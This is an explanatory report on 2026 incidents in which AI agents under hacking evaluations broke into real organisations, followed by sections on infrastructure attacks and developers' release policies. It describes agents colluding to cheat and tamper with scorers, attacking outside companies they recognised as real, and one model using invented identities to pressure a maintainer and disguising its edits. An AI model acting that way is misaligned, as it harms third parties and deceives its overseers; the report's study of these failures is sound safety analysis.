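A person who wanted to break in was behind each of the attacks described so far. A smaller group of researchers had warned that an AI system might attack computers nobody had told it to attack, to help it finish some other task. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Britain's AISI and Meta disclosed that models had done this, or tried to, during hacking tests.

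### Warnings of attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra, then at the American funder Open Philanthropy, argued that a capable model trained with rewards might learn to do whatever raises its score, including deceiving the people who check its work. In the worst case, Cotra wrote, such systems would take control from humans. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors warned specifically about hacking, writing that future AI systems with undesirable goals could plant flaws in software and use them to control the computers behind banking, communications and government.

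These warnings were about much more capable systems than those of the time. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an outside team that later became the nonprofit METR tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help, and found that it couldn't. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a small real example of what the warnings described. Its o1-preview model was doing a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved as intended because the target computer had failed to start. The model instead got the answer by using a mistake in the testing system. OpenAI considered this harmless, but noted that the model had gained extra access when it couldn't reach its goal, much as theorists had predicted.

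Anthropic gave a more serious warning in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the company considered it its best-aligned model (the one that most reliably behaved as its developers intended) but also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model does more harm when it misbehaves, its methods are harder to follow, and people are tempted to supervise it less. Nearly all the severe cases had involved earlier versions. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic conceded that reckless and deceptive behaviors "do not appear to be completely absent" from the final version.

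Anthropic attributed these cases to the model using unwanted means to finish a user's task, not to a hidden goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* pointed out that researchers had worried about this kind of failure for decades.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that a system of AI agents had broken into its servers. It did not know whose model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own.

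OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, gives the company's full account. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. It had reduced their safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had not given them internet access, but the test's isolation failed. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

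*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

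Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, so they didn't need to break into Hugging Face to get them. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each flag. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the flags, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

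Some agents' written reasoning shows that they knew Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but added that the goal was to find a solution. Another stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO". Others read the board and refused to take part.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*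 reported that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. The agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect customer data.

Hugging Face had published its announcement and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day. One internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

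No outside group has confirmed that estimate. METR and Redwood, which took no payment from OpenAI, received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. The evidence about what the agents did and why is much stronger.

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations in six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500.

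The task was again to find a flag, this time by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Irregular, which builds and runs such tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse but had been through their normal safety training. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

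| Model | Who was affected | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Access to login details and several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malware, including one at a security company | Theft of the security company's login details, then further access to its systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
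| Unreleased research model | One company, found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Break-in to an online application | Stopped |

Mythos 5 published its malware on PyPI, a public site where programmers download software, and it stayed there for about an hour. Early in the run, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

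The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins, although the methods were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic thought more advanced models might behave better, because its newest model had stopped, but it warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. That caution is justified, since Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7 and went much further.

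### The two models in AISI's test

UK AISI was testing models on two simulated networks when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had to break into the simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had also deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In a statement on outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) says that AISI's instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain what they could do on the internet.

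In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly called the code malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another agent had left in public and put a server containing exploits online, but the server didn't work and there is no evidence that anyone connected to it.

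AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 came closest to a break-in when it briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a member of the public who was suspicious of its code had opened it. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) therefore somewhat overstates this in saying that the model "hacked into an unauthorized system". Still, AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert.

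Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These figures probably overstate how often a model would do this independently, because one agent carried out most of the activity and left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to think they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw the same behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

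### Meta and the other tests at Irregular

A day after AISI's report, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a hacking test at Irregular. Meta said a misconfiguration had given the model internet access and the model had then exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

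Meta's case is the least documented. Analysts told ABC News that testers had deliberately removed safeguards in the recent incidents, but Meta blamed only the misconfiguration in its statement. Meta probably learned of the break-in from Irregular, which says it notified the AI companies involved in late July.

OpenAI had disclosed a similar case at Irregular the day before. One of its models had broken into a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found and used login details to operate the site. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in another of Irregular's tests in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the model had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google had known about the break-ins since July (Willison, 2026), but the public only learned of them in September. Google said it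 hadn't considered them worth disclosing because they did no harm, so the number of public cases depends partly on what each company chooses to report.

### Unsafe models or badly secured tests

Jason Hausenloy, a policy lead at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told ABC News that everyone should be concerned because models were this capable and "we don't know how to make them safe". Hausenloy asked how a rural hospital or an energy grid could defend itself if a company as well secured as Hugging Face couldn't.

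Arun Sundararajan, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, was also concerned, "but not in a science fiction-y way". On this reading, the models were pursuing the hacking goal that the testers had given them, and they got into outside systems because the testers had failed to secure the test.

Sundararajan's explanation fits the tests at Irregular well. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of its three cases, and initially called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September, fits even better. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times. The testing software didn't let it stop, so it continued until it broke into an outside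 machine and read someone's personal information.

The explanation fits the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI had told its agents to attack a particular piece of software, not another company, and some of them recognised the difference and went ahead. It also doesn't fully explain a case from June, when an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine got into non-public files on an Australian government website, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators have found no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

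OpenAI found afterwards that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, so Hausenloy's claim is too strong if it means that nothing works. But this reduction might not be enough when agents can share what they find. At Hugging Face, one agent designed a way to extract data from the servers, and hundreds were using it within hours.

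Better isolation would also leave part of the cause in place. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training then rewarded them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. Anthropic had partly changed its position by September. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reported that the company now blamed both poor operational security and models that were not "perfectly aligned". That seems the best account of the incidents as a whole, because a properly sealed test would have prevented most of the break-ins but would not have changed what the models would do given the chance.

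Of the earlier warnings, Cotra's matches the Hugging Face incident most closely. To get a high score, the agents tried to manipulate the scorer and the records of their own actions. But METR and Redwood found that the agents' behavior rarely seemed aimed at deceiving humans, Cotra's main worry. Mythos 5 did try to deceive real people in AISI's test, and Anthropic's April warning about models using unwanted means to reach an assigned goal describes that case almost exactly.

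The incidents don't confirm the warning by Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues about systems that seize control of banking or government to pursue their own goals. Anthropic did not see its models try to copy themselves out of the test. OpenAI's agents came somewhat closer, since some stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The known damage was mostly stolen login details and some private data, far less than the HSE attack caused.

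## Damage to infrastructure, banks and public services

The most serious warnings about AI and hacking concern attacks that would cut off water, electricity, money or medical care for large numbers of people at once. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) recounts that they thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that shut down financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Three days after the Axios report, hackers turned up the temperature of the fridges and freezers in about 700 French supermarkets. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says this was not an AI attack, though it looked like the start of what the companies had described.

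### How damage spreads

The ransomware at the HSE harmed one very large organisation, but damage spreads further when many organisations depend on the same thing, often a piece of software. In late October 2026, governments and companies hurried to install updates after AI helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws could in theory let someone control a web server without a password, according to *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (Burrows, 2026). An attacker with an exploit for such a flaw doesn't need to find a new way into each victim.

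An accident in July 2024 gave some idea of how much disruption a cyberattack could cause. The security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Cyberattacks on companies also harm their suppliers and customers. A 2025 attack cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million directly and also hurt its suppliers.

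Banks use the payments they receive during the day to make their own, so if one large bank can't send payments, others may run short even though their own computers are working. In November 2023 ransomware hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades, and ICBC had to put in money to cover the debt.

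Power grids, water plants and large refrigerators rely on industrial control systems. These include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read sensors and open valves or start pumps. A PLC may run for decades. Patching it can mean stopping the plant, and the manufacturer of an old model may no longer issue patches. Many of these devices execute any command they receive, because their designers assumed that nobody outside the plant could send one. Some owners later connected them to the internet so that engineers could work remotely.

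An attacker who gets into a controller still has to know what the equipment does to cause a disaster, and plants often have mechanical safety devices and staff who can run things by hand. Britain and European Union members blame Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Burrows reports that 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter if it had succeeded.

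### NotPetya

NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released on 27 June 2017, is the usual standard of comparison for this kind of damage. The hackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes, so companies that installed its updates also installed the malware.

Once inside a network, NotPetya spread without anyone directing it. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and then lost control of. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of each infected computer and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. A single unpatched computer could therefore disable a whole company's network. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the data, even if a victim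 paid.

The attack targeted Ukraine, but the malware spread around the world through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The journalist Andy Greenberg found that only one copy of the directory that controls access to Maersk's network had survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline. Without that copy, Maersk's recovery would have taken much longer.

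| Company | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million |
| Mondelez (food) | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $129 million |
| **Total** | **about $2.3 billion** |

The often-cited figure of $10 billion is a White House estimate of worldwide damage. It is fairly rough, because the six companies in the table account for less than a quarter of it and many of the other victims never published their losses.

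NotPetya involved no AI, and it spread fully automatically. The attackers could not easily have produced the exploit themselves, and they got it only because the NSA had lost it. Models such as Mythos Preview can now write exploits for some serious flaws in a day or less, so an attacker who wanted to repeat NotPetya would depend less on such a leak. They would still need a motive and a way to reach thousands of companies at once.

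### The argument from past damage

John Halstead, the researcher who doubted in 2025 that AI could attack vital systems, told Transformer that damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". He pointed out that NotPetya may have been the costliest cyberattack in history, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

If an attack as costly as NotPetya happened once every ten years, the average cost would be $1 billion a year. If AI made such attacks ten times as common, they would cost $10 billion a year, still less than 0.01% of world economic output. So Halstead could be quite wrong about how much AI helps attackers and still be right that the damage is modest. His argument fails if AI makes the worst attacks far larger than any so far, or if they do harm that is hard to measure in dollars, such as deaths in hospitals.

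Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, replied in the same article that the past is a poor guide because nobody has used language models like this before. "There isn't a database for it," she said, adding that people might feel safer than they are. She also thought it unwise to wait for something to go wrong and then correct it, because the first failure could be very bad. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that cyberattacks may not usually be as directly disastrous as nuclear war or an engineered disease, but that they can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain.

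Both replies show that a much worse attack is possible, but they give little reason to think one is likely. A better reason to distrust the historical record is that it reflects the choices of the few attackers capable of serious damage. States had to consider retaliation, and criminals mostly wanted to be paid. If AI gives the same abilities to people who care about neither retaliation nor money, past damage will understate the risk, though nobody knows how many such people there are.

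Halstead also argued that AI wasn't good enough to break into the most secure systems. He thought AI that could do so would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). This argument has held up less well than his point about damage. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened research network, although that network had no staff defending it and did not belong to a power station.

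Bruce Schneier told Transformer, "I'm not worried," and said AI would favour defenders in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find. He imagined that within ten years, programming tools would find flaws automatically before a product went on sale. But *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he co-wrote in October 2025, warned that attacks could exceed "our individual and collective capability to handle" them. The two views are compatible if the danger lies mainly in the years before defenders catch up, a period Schneier did call "kind of scary". That period could be long for industrial equipment, because better programming tools won't fix a controller installed in 1998.

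### The warnings of 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, people responsible for whole countries' systems started to issue such warnings. Financial authorities in the United States and Britain did so that month.

On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier AI was developing so fast that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) presented this as a forecast that powerful models could be used in attacks within months. The quoted sentence makes a weaker claim about how quickly an organisation's plans go out of date, which would be hard to prove wrong. If the headline is read as a forecast of the first attacks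 using AI, it was late, because Anthropic had disclosed an extortion campaign run with Claude ten months earlier.

More than 100 people, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on 27 August warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The organisations at risk ranged from hospitals to technology firms. The warning doesn't specify how long the window is, so it can't be checked like the 6 to 12 months in the Axios report.

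In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning about swarms of AI agents. If such agents disabled hundreds of large organisations in the same week, there would not be enough outside specialists, like those who helped Maersk and the HSE recover, to help them all at once. Most would have to wait, and each attack would cost more than it would have on its own. No attack has yet tested this, but in the October campaign described earlier, one hacker's agents tried to get into more than 1,200 websites.

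Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on 3 November that Britain would likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. He expected AI to find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". In its annual report, published the same day, the NCSC judged that AI was more likely to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities.

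Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, advised people to keep enough cash for a few weeks' spending, along with food, water, a generator and a satellite internet terminal (Landymore, 2026, *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*).

Lawson, who published his piece two days after the French attack, thinks the AI companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath will make Washington act. Journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that exaggerated fear is itself risky, because governments that treat AI as a military threat too early could escalate a conflict needlessly.

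Lawson is right that a company's rehearsal for a disaster is no evidence that the disaster is coming. But the failure of earlier predictions is weak evidence of what AI can do now, and by October tests and real intrusions had provided good evidence of its abilities. The timeframe of 6 to 12 months is harder to defend, because testing whether a model can break into a network doesn't show when somebody will decide to use one against a power grid.

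### Water systems in the United States

In July 2026 hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems through programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that their owners had left exposed to the internet. The hackers changed passwords and reassigned network addresses, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand, and some customers were told to boil their water. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, which had been at war since February, according to sources cited in CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026), but the attribution remained uncertain.

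The NSA, the FBI and other US agencies provided the best official evidence of AI's part in attacks on infrastructure. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports their warning on 19 August that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which the energy, water and farming industries use. The agencies wrote that this was "not a theoretical risk". The hackers had disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools and were using internet scanning services to find exposed controllers.

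However, the agencies described hackers scouting targets and preparing their tools, and did not show that AI caused July's boil-water notices. Changing the password on an exposed controller takes little skill, and the hackers in the August warning relied on known vulnerabilities. The headline of *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) therefore goes further than the agencies did by describing AI as "supercharging" hacks of utilities.

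There is more evidence that AI can help attack infrastructure than that attackers have used it to do so. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described tests in which Claude could help develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) of the kind water utilities use. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported further research with similar findings. Few hackers have learned the languages and manuals specific to industrial equipment, so a model that can use them could help attackers more with this equipment than with an ordinary office network.

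Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told Wilson of the *Financial Times* in November that the threat is less than people imagine and worse than most realise. The water attacks fit both parts of that assessment. They interrupted a basic service in several places more easily than most people would have expected, but staff could take over by hand and nothing like a national emergency followed.

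### The freezer attacks

In the early hours of 12 October, hackers took control of refrigeration systems in about 7% of France's 10,000 supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Staff threw away huge amounts of food, and some units overheated and caught fire.

The supermarket chain Intermarché estimated the losses at tens of millions of euros in one day. Even €100 million would be about 1% of the damage from NotPetya. But money is probably not the best measure of an attack on the food supply, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the attack the first large-scale cyberattack aimed at sabotage on French soil.

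On 9 November France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the refrigerator hacks. Prosecutors said the attackers had used Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. This suggests Iranian involvement, but a careful attacker could fake both. Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). Iran routinely denies such operations.

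A second wave on 2 November hit shops in several countries, including Sweden, Belgium and France. The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026) quoted Horne as calling it "just the foothills". That week hackers also tried to raise the temperature at several French blood banks, but defenders stopped them before they damaged any blood. It is less clear who was responsible for the second wave. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, thought Russia was a reasonable first suspect.

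There is no public evidence that AI played a part in these attacks. Horne said that the French attack was not an AI attack. The refrigeration systems were old, no longer received updates, and were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. The firm behind many of the units also said that several were obsolete or running outdated software. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear link between the freezer attacks and AI or automation. Landymore thought it likely that the hackers had used AI "to some degree" because so many programmers do, which may be true, but the same reasoning would apply to nearly every cyberattack of 2026.

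The freezers are still relevant to the warnings because they show that a state could do this sort of damage without AI, through weaknesses that had gone unused for years. The motive changed in 2026 because Iran was at war. Horne is concerned that AI will quickly find many more such weaknesses for anyone with a motive to use them.

### Binance and the October espionage campaign

In the largest loss of the year, hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Investigators blamed North Korea, which denies it. The sum is more than four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and about seven times all the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025. It also exceeds the hundreds of millions that Halstead said very large attacks cost. The theft is not quite comparable with NotPetya, though,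 because the money moved to someone else, whereas NotPetya destroyed working systems.

The evidence that the hackers used AI is weak here too. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Axios that the thieves had likely used automation to move the money and cover their tracks. An ordinary program can split a sum into thousands of transfers without AI. The thieves also moved the money after the theft, so Chainalysis's finding is not evidence that they used AI to break into Binance.

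The evidence is much stronger for an espionage campaign that same month. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, had targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, including government agencies and telecommunications companies. The hackers used Artex, one of the ready-made agent systems that the NCSC later warned about, with a DeepSeek model and a commercial one. The agents carried out much of the operation. Google described another China-linked group that used automated testing tools and gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes.

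Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, tried Artex and thought no human could match its speed and scale in probing websites. He added that it still needs weaknesses to exploit and is "not magic". CrowdStrike's figure of 200 is the number of organisations the hackers targeted, not the number they broke into. Spying of this kind does not shut anything down, but hackers who get into a telephone network to listen can sometimes use the same access later to switch it off.

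## How AI developers decide that a model is too dangerous to release openly

Vapor Panda's agents ran partly on a commercial model, so at least one company could in principle have refused to serve the hackers. Since 2023 the leading developers have tried to define in advance, in written policies, which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI on 18 December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies are voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

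### What each company counts as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of hacking capability. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

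In April 2025, OpenAI cut the levels in its 2023 framework to these two and tied each to specific duties. Its separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also covers models that enable people to carry out large attacks they couldn't have managed before.

Both of OpenAI's levels describe a model's abilities, and the company set them where it thinks severe harm becomes possible. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Reaching the financial part of that definition would take at least twenty attacks as costly as NotPetya. A High rating means that OpenAI can no longer count on the model being too weak to cause such harm, not that the company expects it to.

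Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is closer to what people worry about, but it is much harder to measure because it depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their victims defend themselves. No test of a model can measure those things, so an outsider who knew all of a Gemini model's test scores still couldn't say whether it had crossed the threshold.

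Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions that September to focus on the most serious threats. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The new tier covers biological and similar weapons, and models that might evade human control, but not hacking.

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. The table of dangerous abilities in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. The policy's changelog, which goes back to 2023, doesn't mention a hacking threshold either.

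Anthropic has changed its promises more than its definitions. According to GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated that it would neither train nor release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate protections. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

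That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and outsiders will find it hard to hold a company to a promise that depends on what its rivals do.

### Who runs the tests and who decides

All three companies test a model before its release, and often during development. They combine automated hacking tests with the judgement of specialists. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the level it considers dangerous, so that it has time to prepare. It also tries to give the model the tools and computing power a real attacker might supply. A model that fails with only a prompt may succeed with better tools, as the hacking agents of 2024 did.

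The companies differ in what happens next.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What must follow | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards | Before outside release, a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) | Nothing specific to hacking; a general risk report every three to six months |

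In every case, the company that wants to sell the model judges whether it is safe to sell. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes parts of Google's latest update but calls its governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement. Anthropic's policy goes furthest towards outside scrutiny, but it requires an outside review only for models that could automate AI research, and only if the company has removed important details from its public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for such a review.

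Google also allows itself to conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company already offers a similarly capable one with weak safeguards. Anthropic permits such reasoning too, but its board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on it. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the weakest safeguards on the market become the standard for everyone.

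### The first "High" rating

In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programmers, scored 76%, but OpenAI still rated it below its High threshold. On 10 December OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) warned that the trend would probably continue and said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made this sound more certain than it was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex, the next programming model, as "very capable" at hacking but still below the threshold.

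Accounts differ on which OpenAI model crossed the threshold first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named GPT-5.3-Codex. According to a summary of the *GPT-5.4 System Card*, GPT-5.4, released a month later, was the first model with built-in safeguards against hacking.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to get the same treatment, which probably explains the confusion over which model came first. But Altman overstated the finding when he wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High. OpenAI said in the card that it had no definitive evidence of that and was taking precautions because it couldn't rule it out.

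| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High safeguards on a general-purpose model for the first time |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical |

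OpenAI's December warning came true within two months, but OpenAI also made the decision that fulfilled it, so the outcome is weak evidence of the company's forecasting skill.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public despite the rating. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automatic monitors also looked for suspicious activity and passed the riskiest requests to an older, weaker model. Security professionals could apply for fuller access.

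### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic went further by announcing Mythos Preview but giving it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

No written threshold required this decision. Anthropic had revised its policy five days earlier, and none of the changes it has listed since then removed a rule on hacking. One of the revisions clarified that the company could pause work on a model whenever it chose (Anthropic, 2026).

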